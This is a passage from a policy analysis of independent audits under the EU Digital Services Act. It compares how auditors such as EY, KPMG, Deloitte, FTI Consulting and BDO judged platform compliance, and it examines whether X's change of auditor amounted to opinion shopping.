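In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO, which took over from FTI Consulting as X's auditor, gave no conclusion on ten provisions. The Commission's proceedings suggested that X's measures might break the law, but BDO had not obtained enough documentation of the Commission's reasons and benchmarks, so it felt unable to identify all the risks or design adequate tests. BDO made its overall opinion negative because of the missing conclusions, which was stricter than the regulation requires. The opinion would otherwise have been "positive with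 comments".

Holznagel objects that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it, and he considers several possible excuses. Confidentiality would justify blacking out passages in the public report, but the auditor could still do the work. A platform's refusal to cooperate might justify a disclaimer, but EY wrote that Meta had "cooperated fully". The right against self-incrimination, which the auditors did not invoke, is very limited for companies and would at most keep evidence out of proceedings for fines.

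Holznagel's best textual argument rests on Article 10 of the Delegated Regulation, under which external signs of risk give an auditor reasonable doubts, and reasonable doubts oblige it to run tests. The article lists official reports and guidance as examples of such signs, and Holznagel would add the opening of an investigation. If he is right, auditors should test more rigorously when an investigation opens, but the firms treat it as a reason to stop.

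Unseen evidence is also a much stronger reason to withhold a positive conclusion than a negative one. The Commission's file might well reveal a breach at a platform that the auditor was about to pass. But an auditor that has already found a clear breach can report it without the file, unless the file is likely to excuse the platform. FTI Consulting did so while proceedings against X were open, reporting that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments. BDO's point about missing benchmarks would also rule out conclusions that auditors do reach on many vague duties, since those duties lack official benchmarks too.

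Albert suspects that the firms' unstated motive is to avoid liability. If an auditor passes a platform and the Commission later finds a breach, the firm could face legal or professional trouble. He wrote that, as of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice. If auditors also followed it during appeals, they could stay silent on a disputed duty for years.

### Reputation, liability and discipline

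Publication somewhat strengthens DeAngelo's argument that a large firm has more to lose, because the Big Four's names appear on the DSA reports.

Lawsuits are a weaker threat, because auditors try to limit who can sue over their reports. BDO accepts responsibility only to X, as far as the law permits. EY restricts its YouTube report to Google, the Commission and the national regulator, and says the service's users should not rely on it. Courts may not honour every clause, but if they do, the most likely claimant is the client, which is poorly placed to complain about a benchmark it wrote.

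A claimant would also have to show that the auditor made an error. Overlooking a false bank balance is a factual error. But if an auditor accepts a lenient reading of "timely" and no court has defined the word, it can argue that the reading was reasonable at the time. This defence will weaken as courts and the Commission decide cases. For now, liability probably discourages definite conclusions more than leniency, because an auditor that issues a disclaimer reaches no conclusion that a later ruling could contradict.

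Professional discipline can apply without a lawsuit. The IAASB's standard assumes that the audit team follows an ethics code and that the firm has a quality-control system. Auditors who are not accountants may use the standard only if they follow rules at least as demanding. While the DSA audit rules were being drafted, the non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked in *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* who would check that auditors meet such commitments ("Who will audit the auditors?"). The client is responsible for that check before it appoints an auditor.

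Accountants have their own regulators, which can impose real penalties. In November 2025, according to the DSA Observatory, the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years. The case, which was unrelated to X or the DSA, is evidence that regulators punish misconduct, but also that professional rules failed to prevent it for years. Faking evidence is clearly an offence, but a firm that documents its work honestly and accepts a lax benchmark may break no rule that a disciplinary body could easily enforce.

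### Public reports and the threat of fines

In the memorandum that accompanied the Delegated Regulation, the European Commission wrote that published audit reports would offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". The Commission prescribed a common template for the reports, and auditors must take published audits of similar services into account when they assess risk. Later auditors should therefore notice if one firm accepts a practice that another criticises.

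KPMG (2025), itself a DSA auditor, compared the first-round audit reports and found their structures generally consistent. Outsiders have learned things from the reports that platforms had not volunteered. For example, Holznagel discovered that Facebook had no definition of "without undue delay" for notices from trusted flaggers, the expert organisations whose notices of illegal content get priority.

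Researchers can expose disagreements between auditors by comparing their public reports, but they cannot overturn a pass. Researchers writing for the DSA Observatory compared how eight audits dealt with Article 26(2), which requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial. The auditors interpreted the duty differently, and all eight platforms passed.

Readers also see the conclusions more easily than the work behind them. Albert notes that researchers struggled to make out the auditors' methods and evidence. In the consultation on the rules, some auditors asked for a less detailed report, and some audit firms and platforms preferred overall opinions to separate conclusions. The Commission kept the separate conclusions, but these requests fit poorly with the argument that publicity keeps auditors strict.

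Publicity also puts pressure on platforms. The accounting firm Grant Thornton warns potential clients on its sales page, *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, that customers, competitors and the media will see any non-compliance. That gives a platform a reason to fix its breaches before the audit, but equally a reason to prefer an auditor that reports fewer of them.

The last restraint is the Commission's power to fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, so even a 2% chance of the maximum fine is an expected loss of €60 million. A platform that reasons this way should want its auditor to find breaches before the Commission does. KPMG staff, in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, cite the €120 million fine on X in December 2025, the first under the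 DSA, as a sign that the Commission is ready to act.

How strongly the threat of a fine deters a platform depends on the chance of getting caught. The fine on X concerned its verification badge and advertising transparency. The Commission had also been investigating X's systemic risk duties since December 2023, but had not reached a decision two years later. Lenient audits reduce the chance of detection further, because the Commission uses audits as one of its sources. Because the platform pays any fine, the threat puts pressure on a lenient auditor only if the platform responds by demanding stricter work.

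### The case for discretion

Defenders of the regime also argue that auditors need room for judgement because services differ. The European Commission contrasts the sale of illegal goods on marketplaces with the spread of illegal content on social networks. For the duty to protect minors, it expects auditors to find out how minors use the service, whether its age checks work, and whether it can detect people who want to harm minors. A test designed for a video app popular with teenagers would reveal little about a hotel-booking site. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), an article on sampling and legal content analysis, likewise rejects a one-size-fits-all approach to DSA audits.

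Fixed tests can also become outdated. CCIA Europe, the technology industry's trade association, argued in its *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Regulation* (2023) that audit methods must be able to evolve. If the law prescribed a fixed set of test accounts and searches, a platform could learn to behave well only for those, and one redesign of its recommender system could make them irrelevant. Solarova and colleagues, who criticise current audits, agree that too much standardisation would produce rigid frameworks that cannot keep up with changing algorithms.

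Solarova and colleagues also argue, however, that auditors still rely on methods made for static systems. The techniques in ISAE 3000 come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow. Recommender systems change with each update and respond to each user. The paper cites research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the explanation for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented. An auditor could catch this error by setting up test accounts, but could easily miss it by only comparing the explanations with the company's documents. In its YouTube report, EY gives no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms.

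CCIA Europe also wanted audits to leave out duties that lack a yes-or-no answer until regulators and courts had clarified them. This would spare auditors from guessing, but it would exclude the systemic risk duties, where adaptable methods would be most useful.

The case for discretion is stronger for test methods than for pass marks. A marketplace and a video app need different tests, but there is no obvious reason for two video apps with similar users to have different deadlines for answering complaints. Public guidance can narrow the range of acceptable standards while letting auditors choose the tests. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, for example, no longer treat a user's own declaration of age as sufficient, but allow several kinds of age check. The KPMG staff writing in Compact suggest that platforms could use the guidelines as benchmarks and explain any departures,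 which auditors could then challenge. Because the guidelines are not binding, an auditor may still accept a platform's reasons for ignoring them.

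## The view that vague audit criteria matter more than the choice of auditor

Some critics of the DSA audits argue that the law leaves its central terms undefined, that the main firms respond with much the same cautious method, and that the audit is shallow whoever performs it. A platform gains from choosing its auditor only if auditors differ, so if these critics are right, clearer criteria would improve audits more than changing who picks the auditor.

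Most of this argument comes from three writers, though none puts it in quite this form. Holznagel criticises auditors for refusing to interpret the law. In *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Chapman (2025) stresses that missing definitions make comparing audits of recommender systems like comparing "apples to artichokes". Zornetta (2026), who examined all 19 first-round reports in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, objects that platforms in effect set the criteria for their own audits. EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out every first-round audit except those of X and Wikipedia, so platforms had few firms to compare. But Chapman and Zornetta also argue that results depend on which firm does the work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that auditors share a single method.

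### Auditing as ritual

Before the DSA, the accounting scholar Michael Power developed the idea that an audit can be thorough on paper but shallow in substance. He did so in *The Audit Society* (1997), after audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Power argued that they spread more because of political demand for accountability than because of evidence that they worked.

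An auditor can't watch a hospital treat every patient, so it checks the hospital's own system for monitoring treatment. Power called this the "control of control". This kind of audit gives the hospital a reason to produce things an auditor can check, such as written policies, minutes and scores. The auditor may then end up examining documents that have little effect on patients, or staff may focus on what is measured and neglect the rest. The audit reassures outsiders either way, because they can rarely observe its quality and accept the procedure as a sign of it.

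None of this requires a lenient or dishonest auditor. If the same is true of platforms, replacing EY with KPMG would change little.

### What EY tested against

EY's audit of Facebook relied on the DSA's wording and Meta's definitions, such as 72 hours for "timely" and seven infringements a year for "frequently". In its YouTube report, EY says it could accept a Google definition as reasonable, accept it and recommend an improvement, or find it insufficient. In the last case, it would either fail the platform on that obligation or decide that it lacked the criteria to reach a conclusion. EY said its professional standards "prohibit" auditors from developing their own criteria, so it would not write a better definition. Audit firms have some choice over which standards they follow. Zornetta reports that the auditors of X and Wikipedia did not rely on ISAE 3000, and X's auditor applied its own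 readability tests. A platform's choice of auditor may therefore also affect which standards govern the audit.

Some of the definitions EY accepted add almost nothing to the law. Article 12 requires platforms to let users communicate "rapidly" with a point of contact. Under Google's benchmark, communication is rapid if the required steps do not hinder users from sending their message. The benchmark sets no limit on clicks or minutes. EY tried each contact option from an EU internet address and passed YouTube.

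EY's error limits look more exact. Its usual threshold for YouTube required a control to work for at least 95% of the period and errors to stay within 5%. For large populations, it sampled as few as 25 cases if it had evidence from several sources, and more (60, for example) if it had only one control or relied on direct testing. If a platform misses its own deadline in 5% of cases, a random sample of 25 has about a 28% chance of including no late cases (0.95²⁵), compared with about 5% for a sample of 60 (0.95⁶⁰). The smaller sample is a weak test by itself, although EY enlarged it to at least 40 if it found one random error.

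A platform can fail an audit even when the auditor uses the platform's own definition. YouTube had given itself four days to send explanations of its moderation decisions to an EU database, and EY found that 14% were late. YouTube might have passed with a looser deadline, so this method can penalise a platform for setting itself a strict benchmark. Deloitte was stricter with Zalando, an online fashion shop, concluding that explanations sent several weeks after a decision could not count as "without undue delay".

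### Risk assessments and algorithms on paper

The systemic risk duties are the vaguest in the DSA, and Holznagel found that auditors mostly checked the platforms' procedures. For YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons for the probability and severity scores Google gave each risk. Holznagel saw no clear sign that EY had questioned the criteria or assessed the risks itself. An auditor who works this way can confirm that Google followed a documented method but not that the scores are right.

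The Delegated Regulation requires auditors to analyse whether the platform assessed its risks "diligently" and whether its countermeasures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Holznagel concedes, however, that most of the detailed provisions direct auditors to examine how the platform did its assessment.

EY's checks on governance come closest to what Power described. Article 41 requires a platform's management to devote sufficient time to managing risk. EY judged the time reasonable after reading agendas and minutes and taking account of quarterly and ad hoc meetings between the board and the compliance officers. It also confirmed that the compliance officers had reviewed Google's risk assessment and presented the results to the board. EY could complete these checks by inspecting Google's records, without finding out what YouTube recommends to a 14-year-old.

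EY refused to give assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms, explaining that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls this statement a "white flag" and argues that such doubts are a reason to test the algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain statements similar to EY's.

The firms did do some work on algorithms. EY inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender system and found that the main parameters matched Google's public description. This kind of check can show that a description is false, but it can't show whether an accurately described system causes harm.

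### How far the methods differed

Chapman, who works at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, compared how auditors examined the rules on recommender systems. One rule requires platforms to give users a "directly and easily accessible" way to change how a system ranks content. EY audited Pinterest, Facebook and Snap, which owns Snapchat, but the three companies defined this phrase differently. Pinterest took it to mean a pop-up where the ranking happens, reachable with one click. Facebook took it to mean entry points that are intuitive, reliable and easy to find. Snap required only that the tools be available to all users. A setting six menus deep could therefore meet Snap's definition but not Pinterest's.

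The auditors also used different evidence to check whether the user's choice works. The table combines Chapman's comparison with what Solarova and colleagues found in the TikTok report.

| Platform | Auditor | Evidence that changing the setting changes the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | The platform's "system card" and a sample of changes |
| Pinterest | EY | Model documentation and code |
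| Snapchat | EY | A sample of systems, to see whether Snap had tested and approved them under its own policies |
| YouTube | EY | Recommendations before and after a change of setting |
| TikTok | KPMG | Too little evidence to judge the effect over the whole period |
| X | FTI Consulting | No substantive tests, because the audit lacked the resources |

The four EY audits differ from one another about as much as they differ from the other audits. EY compared actual recommendations for YouTube but apparently relied on documents for Facebook. A platform could not have predicted the depth of its audit from the firm's name, which is evidence against the view that the choice of firm is decisive. The audits also don't suggest a shared method, because EY could run a stronger test and did not do so for every client. The difference may be due to the platforms' systems, the teams involved or the terms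 each client negotiated. If the terms explain it, a platform can negotiate a less demanding audit without looking for a more lenient firm.

Solarova and colleagues found similar differences in how auditors checked the ban on showing minors ads based on profiling. The ban applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. EY accepted Meta's definition, which relied on users' stated ages. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure. They also note that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while other platforms received positive conclusions based on claims with little visible support. If that pattern holds, a platform can receive a negative conclusion because its auditor was candid about the evidence.

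By Zornetta's counts, EY's audits found full compliance for 94% of the obligations on which they reached a conclusion, compared with 79% for both Deloitte and KPMG. FTI Consulting, usually considered the strictest, found full compliance for 89% at X. The gap makes it doubtful that the firms are uniformly lenient, but it can't be used to rank them by strictness, because they audited different companies. Booking.com alone accounts for 17 of Deloitte's 22 findings of outright non-compliance. Part of the gap may also come from classification, since Zornetta's categories don't exactly match the three conclusions in the Delegated Regulation.

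### Testing the feed without profiling

Article 38 requires a platform to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. An auditor can check this by opening the app, finding the setting and taking a screenshot. This catches some breaches. According to Meta, the first audit found that Facebook Dating had not offered users a way to avoid recommendations based on their activity on Meta's apps. Meta fixed this in February 2024.

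Facebook's main feed passes the same check. EY reported that users could select and modify their preferred option at any time and that the function was directly and easily accessible.

A more demanding test would check whether the option stops profiling. An auditor could create two accounts with the same language, location and followed pages, then watch football videos on one and cookery videos on the other for two weeks. With profiling switched off, both accounts should get much the same feed. If the football account still gets more football, the platform is probably using that account's viewing history.

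The NGOs that complained about Facebook and Instagram were concerned instead that the setting did not last. To test this, the auditor would select the option, close the app and reopen it after an hour, a day and a week. It would repeat the test in a web browser and after an update, recording which feed appeared each time. If the setting resets at every visit, a person who opens the app ten times a day must select it ten times. Someone who remembers half the time will see the profiled feed on half of their visits, even though the option is easy to find.

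An auditor who finds that a setting keeps resetting still needs a criterion to decide whether the platform complies with Article 38. Holznagel reads the article as requiring a somewhat effective choice, so the setting would fail. A platform could reply that the article requires it to offer an option, not to remember the user's choice. An auditor who accepts that reply would pass the platform even after weeks of careful testing, and so would have little reason to test. Holznagel's reading would make the test necessary, because a screenshot cannot show whether a setting lasts.

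In this example, the criterion determines which evidence the auditor collects and what that evidence means. The choice of auditor still matters if firms interpret the criterion differently and platforms know how each firm interprets it.

### Would a market of lenient firms look different?

Suppose the main firms really were equally lenient. That would refute the claim that platforms benefit from choosing among the existing firms.

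Similarity among audit firms would not show that client choice is harmless. If thorough firms lose bids and the others soften their reports to keep clients, the surviving firms will look alike because clients can choose their auditor. Vague law and shared professional standards could produce the same similarity without that pressure.

It is hard to separate these explanations using the first round of audits. No audit firm yet had a record of DSA audits that clients could reward or punish, so selection could have influenced the audits only through proposals, reputations from other work and the audit firms' own expectations.

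Comparing clear duties with vague ones is one way to tell the explanations apart. If vagueness is the main problem, auditors should readily report breaches of duties that the law spells out, whereas auditors who mainly want to please clients should be lenient there too. The reports fit the vagueness explanation better. The three findings that Meta had yet to resolve in November 2024 all concerned information missing from its transparency reports, such as a breakdown of moderation measures by type of violation. In the second round, KPMG counted negative conclusions on Article 16(5) in 43% of reports. That article requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about a notice and how to contest the decision.

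These findings are only moderate evidence that auditors are independent, because platforms can usually add missing information cheaply. They do not show that an auditor would report a breach if fixing it required a less profitable recommender system.

A change in the criteria would be a better test. If the Commission set a deadline for answering complaints and every firm began to fail platforms that missed it, vagueness would have been the main obstacle. If firms instead protected their clients by shrinking samples or issuing more disclaimers, the commercial relationship would be the likelier cause. Another useful test would be to have the same firm examine the same duty once for a platform and once for a regulator.

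On the evidence so far, vague criteria explain the first round of audits better than clients' choice of auditor does. But both can contribute, since vague criteria let auditors be lenient and client choice can favour the firms most willing to do so.

### Firmer criteria and their costs

Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the DSA, test more and invite outside experts to contribute. If they do not, he suggests, the Commission could treat an inadequate audit as the platform's breach of Article 37, or question the auditor's qualifications. Chapman wants common definitions of key terms, based on research into readable notices and interface design. Chapman would also require auditors to meet minimum standards of evidence and use more of the platforms' own data, such as the results of user tests.

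Zornetta proposes uniform benchmarks and a duty to compare a platform's disclosures with each other. X's first audit shows why the comparison matters. FTI Consulting found X compliant with the duty to submit explanations, even though X reported 19,828 automated moderation actions for breaches of its terms of service and none of its explanations in the EU database mentioned automated means. Even a comparatively strict auditor can miss a discrepancy if its criterion requires only that the platform submit explanations.

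*Doing Audits Right?* proposes using sampling and legal content analysis to check the moderation decisions themselves. A sample of 25 cases contains about one for each of the EU's 24 official languages, so it cannot reveal that moderation fails in one of them. Deloitte tested just 16 notices at Zalando. The paper discusses stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides content by language, country or type and samples each group separately. Auditors should also time their samples to suit the risk, for example by covering the weeks before an election.

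In the paper's version of legal content analysis, at least two people judge each item against a codebook of legal tests, and a team of experts settles disagreements. The auditor uses a statistic such as Cohen's kappa to measure how much the coders agree beyond chance. If two coders each label 10 of 100 posts illegal, they would agree on about 82 posts by chance, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa suggests that the codebook is too vague, or the coders too poorly trained, to support a firm conclusion.

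Solarova and colleagues recommend algorithmic testing, which uses automated accounts to imitate users and record how the platform responds. To test the ban on profiling minors for ads, they would create accounts aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 with matching interests. The accounts would use the platform for up to an hour a day over, say, 20 days. If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer ads related to their interests than the adults' accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

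That conclusion would be premature, because a small experiment can miss a real difference, and an ad for running shoes beside a fitness video may have been chosen to match the video rather than the user's profile. The paper acknowledges that such tests are technically demanding, that simulated users behave differently from real ones, and that results are hard to replicate. The method also cannot be used to examine governance or security, so the paper proposes it as an addition to conventional audits.

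Audit standards can be too rigid. When the Commission consulted on the audit rules, Jaursch, Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, asked for standardised risk scenarios but criticised numerical benchmarks for the probability and severity of risks. Every auditor could examine the same scenario, such as a 14-year-old who searches for diet tips and receives videos that promote eating disorders. But if the rules required action whenever a platform scored a risk above three out of five, platforms would have a reason to score risks at three or lower.

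A fixed threshold can also lower standards. If "timely" officially meant "within 72 hours", the audit would give a platform that now answers within 24 hours no reason to stay that fast. And if Power is right, more detailed criteria may simply produce more paperwork. To avoid that, the criteria would have to describe what happens to users. For example, "the chosen feed is still active after a week" is harder to satisfy with a document than "the provider has a policy on user settings".

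The result would also depend on who writes the standard, since audit firms and platforms have more staff and experience for the task than most NGOs.

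## Do platforms replace strict auditors with lenient ones?

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. According to the DSA Observatory, only two of the 19 platforms changed auditors for the second round: X replaced FTI Consulting with BDO, and AliExpress left KPMG.

Two of the 19 services changed auditor, or about 11%, which is roughly double the yearly rate at which companies change their financial auditors. With so few cases, the difference means little. If each service had a 5% chance of changing auditor, there would be about a one in four chance of two or more changes. Google and Meta each own several of the services, so there were fewer than 19 separate decisions.

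X was one of the two services that changed auditors, and the only one of the 19 with negative conclusions on the systemic risk duties. It left the auditor that had reached those conclusions. This could be a coincidence, since two changes spread at random over 19 services would include X about 11% of the time. The reports that X and its two auditors published make it possible to examine the change in more detail.

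### FTI Consulting's findings and X's reply

FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* covers the year to 23 August 2024 and contains nine negative conclusions. The most serious ones are about Articles 34(2) and 35(1), which are part of the systemic risk duties.

Article 34(2) requires a platform to consider how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and data practices affect systemic risks. FTI Consulting wanted X to assess each recommender system separately and to assess the risks of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a safeguard, although leaving such posts online can also increase risk. The DSA Observatory adds that X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it for the auditor.

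Under Article 35(1), a platform must take effective measures against the risks it has found. X judged its measures by how much forbidden content its own systems had missed and users had reported. FTI Consulting found no other test of effectiveness and concluded that X could not confirm that its measures reduced risk.

X had to answer these findings in writing. Its *Audit Implementation Report* responds to 37 findings and accepts many of the less demanding recommendations. For example, X repaired its contact page in seven languages and promised fuller board minutes. But it declined to act on Articles 34(2) and 35(1) until the Commission had finished investigating them, citing "significant regulatory uncertainty" and the risk that the auditor's findings would conflict with the Commission's decision. It gave the same reason for rejecting two recommendations about its public archive of advertisements.

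This is a poor reason for doing nothing about Article 34(2). The Commission might have asked for more than FTI Consulting did, but it is hard to imagine it penalising X for assessing its recommender systems one by one.

X also objected to one of the auditor's benchmarks. Article 28(1) requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors. FTI Consulting read this vague duty as requiring strong age verification and suggested an industry standard, IEEE 2089.1, as a guide. X replied in writing that the standard allows the collection of extra personal data, such as biometrics, whereas Article 28(3) does not oblige platforms to process extra data to find out who is a minor. It called it "not appropriate" to introduce the standard as a DSA obligation through an audit. X had a different auditor by the next audit.

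### The two reports compared

BDO signed its engagement letter with X on 26 March 2025 and examined the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. It reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty. The table shows how BDO treated the nine duties on which FTI Consulting had reached negative conclusions.

| Duty | Main objection in 2024 (FTI Consulting) | Conclusion in 2025 (BDO) |
|---|---|---|
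| Report on content moderation, Art. 15(1) | No reasons for complaints; no error rates or safeguards for automated tools | Positive |
| Notices of illegal content, Art. 16(3) | No check whether content illegal in one EU country is also illegal in others | Positive |
| Further reporting, Art. 24(1) | No figures on out-of-court disputes; no breakdown of suspensions | Positive |
| Ban on manipulative design, Art. 25(1) | No established process for finding such design | No conclusion |
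| Explanation of recommender systems, Art. 27(2) | Unclear and incomplete | Positive |
| Protection of minors, Art. 28(1) | X accepts the age that users enter | Positive |
| Risk assessment, Art. 34(2) | Not robust; recommender systems not fully assessed | No conclusion |
| Risk reduction, Art. 35(1) | No proof that the measures work | No conclusion |
| Reporting by language, Art. 42(2) | No accuracy figures for each language | Positive |

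The three conclusions are missing because BDO's policy is not to judge duties that the Commission is investigating. FTI Consulting had reached a conclusion on nine of the ten provisions affected, and six were favourable, so X also lost some passes because of the policy.

The other six negatives all became plain passes, which the policy cannot explain. But X had changed its conduct on four of the six duties. BDO found that X's transparency reports had begun to give the reasons for complaints, the number of disputes, a breakdown of suspensions and accuracy figures for each language. X had also rewritten its explanation of recommender systems in response to FTI Consulting's feedback. A strict auditor might have passed X on those four too.

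X had announced no change on the remaining two articles, 16(3) and 28(1). FTI Consulting may have asked for too much on Article 16(3). The provision describes when a notice gives a platform knowledge of illegal content, and doesn't explicitly require the platform to check the law of other countries. FTI Consulting itself thought the Commission would need to clarify what it expected. BDO applied an easier test, which was whether X's form collects enough information to judge a notice.

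The protection of minors is the clearest case of two auditors applying different standards to similar conduct. FTI Consulting failed X because children can lie about their age. BDO passed X after checking that it removes users under 13 and restricts advertising to those under 18. The published description of BDO's tests is partly blacked out, and the visible text mentions no check on whether users give their true age. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, self-declared age is not sufficient, which is closer to FTI Consulting's position. The guidelines came out two weeks after BDO's audited period ended, so BDO could fairly have judged X without them.

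Milder criticisms also disappeared. On at least five other duties, FTI Consulting had passed X with comments, X had declined to follow the recommendation, and BDO then passed X without comment. One was Article 14(4), which requires platforms to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". FTI Consulting suspected that X treated verified accounts and accounts with many followers differently, and recommended consistent enforcement. X replied that context matters and kept its process. BDO defined this standard as "Performed in accordance with X's policies". By that definition, X would comply even if its policies favoured large accounts, as long as it followed them.

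BDO attached comments to 14 duties, each time because no relevant event had occurred and it could examine only X's procedures. One of the 14 is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. BDO found that X had made no such suspensions in ten months, but passed X on this duty because a procedure existed. On a platform of this size, some users probably qualified for suspension. X may have dealt with them under its own rules instead, but BDO does not explore this in its report.

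BDO's report is also less thorough in other places. X had signed the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, and BDO gave X a single positive conclusion for the whole code. According to KPMG staff writing in Compact, five of the seven platforms that signed the code published audit results for its commitments. On Article 14(1), BDO wrote that X had "partially complied" but labelled the conclusion positive.

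In the second round, X had almost nothing to answer. X (2025) has ten entries instead of 37, and none contains a recommendation.

However, FTI Consulting passed X on researchers' access to public data and, with some comments, on the advertising archive. Both were among the three grounds on which the Commission fined X in December 2025, as Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The third was X's blue checkmark, which the Commission found misleading. FTI Consulting had failed X on manipulative design, but in its summary it criticised X for lacking a process to find such design and did not mention the checkmark. X therefore replaced an auditor that was stricter than BDO on several duties but had missed breaches.

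### Why X may have changed auditors

The DSA Observatory suspects that X wanted an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinions. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, whose guidance made it predictable that BDO would give no opinion on duties under investigation. But EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to the same group, so X would probably have got the same disclaimers from most firms with DSA experience. X's choice of BDO is therefore weaker evidence that it shopped for a lenient auditor than its departure from FTI Consulting is.

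X has not explained the change in either of its replies, and the DSA doesn't require a reason. BDO's report notes only that another organisation performed the previous audit. There are several innocent explanations:

- **Quality.** FTI Consulting's summary table prints the text of the wrong paragraph beside its finding on Article 16(3). The firm also defined reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee", which is looser than the definition in the Delegated Regulation. A careful client could have preferred a firm that followed ISAE 3000, as BDO did.
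- **Cost or convenience.** BDO's declaration of interests mentions assurance work and "related permissible professional services" for X. If the relationship existed before the audit, X may simply have turned to a firm it knew. An existing relationship would also give BDO more business to lose.
- **The auditor's own decision.** FTI Consulting may not have wanted the work again. It reported that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had reduced the evidence it could collect. X also declined a live discussion about its moderators' qualifications.

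The first explanation is hard to reconcile with BDO's report, which also contains slips and used methods no more demanding than FTI Consulting's on the duties where the two reports can be compared. The other two explanations remain possible. The timing fits all three, because X signed with BDO about seven months after it received FTI's report, which is long enough for either a dispute or an ordinary tender.

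Changing auditors did not protect X from the Commission, which fined it about three months after BDO's report. If X changed auditors because it wanted a better opinion, it got a shorter list of demands and a second report with no negative conclusion on its systemic risk duties.

### Platforms that kept a critical auditor

Pornhub is the best counterexample, because it had the same auditor as X, FTI Consulting, and failed the same duty. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that checks would push users towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

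Pornhub's decision to stay with its auditor shows that a platform does not always drop an auditor that fails it on an expensive duty. But fewer firms may be willing to audit a pornography site, and Pornhub may have expected any competent auditor to object to its lack of age checks.

The case also supports the claim that auditors have recognisable standards. FTI Consulting failed both X and Pornhub for relying on weak age checks, while BDO passed X. A platform that relies on self-declared age can therefore guess which firm would be more lenient.

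Several of the 19 original platforms also kept auditors that had criticised them. Booking.com kept Deloitte, which had recorded almost twice as many findings of outright non-compliance there as FTI Consulting had at X. Google kept EY after a negative opinion on YouTube, and TikTok kept KPMG after negative conclusions. Platforms therefore seem to tolerate a good deal of criticism, though these cases are weaker evidence of that if the problems were easy to fix, such as missing figures in a transparency report. None of these three platforms had received a negative conclusion on systemic risks.

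AliExpress's departure from KPMG is hard to read as a search for leniency on the systemic risk duties, because KPMG had issued disclaimers on them, not negative conclusions. AliExpress may have wanted easier treatment on other duties, a lower price or better service. Without a known reason, the change is not evidence for or against the claim that platforms replace strict auditors with lenient ones.

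It is too early to count changes of auditor in the third round, because some of the 2026 reports had not appeared when Scott and Jahangir published their overview on 1 December 2026. X's 2026 audit is a better test of disclaimers than its 2025 audit was. BDO had said that it lacked the Commission's reasons, but the December 2025 decision gives them for manipulative design, the advertising archive and researchers' access, which account for five of BDO's ten disclaimers. An auditor that still gives no conclusion on these five provisions will need another justification.

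### Evidence from company accounts and car inspections

Researchers have studied opinion shopping for much longer in markets with more clients, such as financial auditing. The obvious method there is to look at companies that changed auditor after an unfavourable opinion and see what opinion they received next. But a company in financial trouble may get a bad opinion from any auditor. Even if it gets a second bad opinion after switching, the switch may have made that outcome less likely.

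In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox estimated how the audit opinions UK companies received were related to their characteristics and their decisions to keep or change auditor. He then used the estimates to predict the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision. Companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often. Lennox concluded that UK companies did shop successfully for opinions, whereas earlier studies had found little sign of success.

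This method can detect shopping that a count of auditor changes misses. In an invented example, company A has a 20% chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 10% chance if it changes, so it changes. Company B's chances are the reverse, so it stays. Both choose the more lenient option, but only A appears in a count of changes.

The finding applies to platforms in that keeping an auditor can be as strategic as dropping one. But the method cannot yet be applied to DSA audits, because it needs many changes of auditor and good measures of each client's condition. The first two rounds of audits produced only two changes. Accounting researchers can use profits and debts to predict which companies deserve a warning, but no comparable figures exist for how well a platform protects minors or elections. The incentive to avoid a bad opinion also differs, since an unfavourable opinion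 on a company's accounts can alarm lenders and investors, while a negative DSA opinion carries no automatic penalty.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. The state required the tests, but drivers chose and paid the station. Stations with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The study concluded that competition led stations to offer illegal leniency, because drivers wanted it and could go elsewhere.

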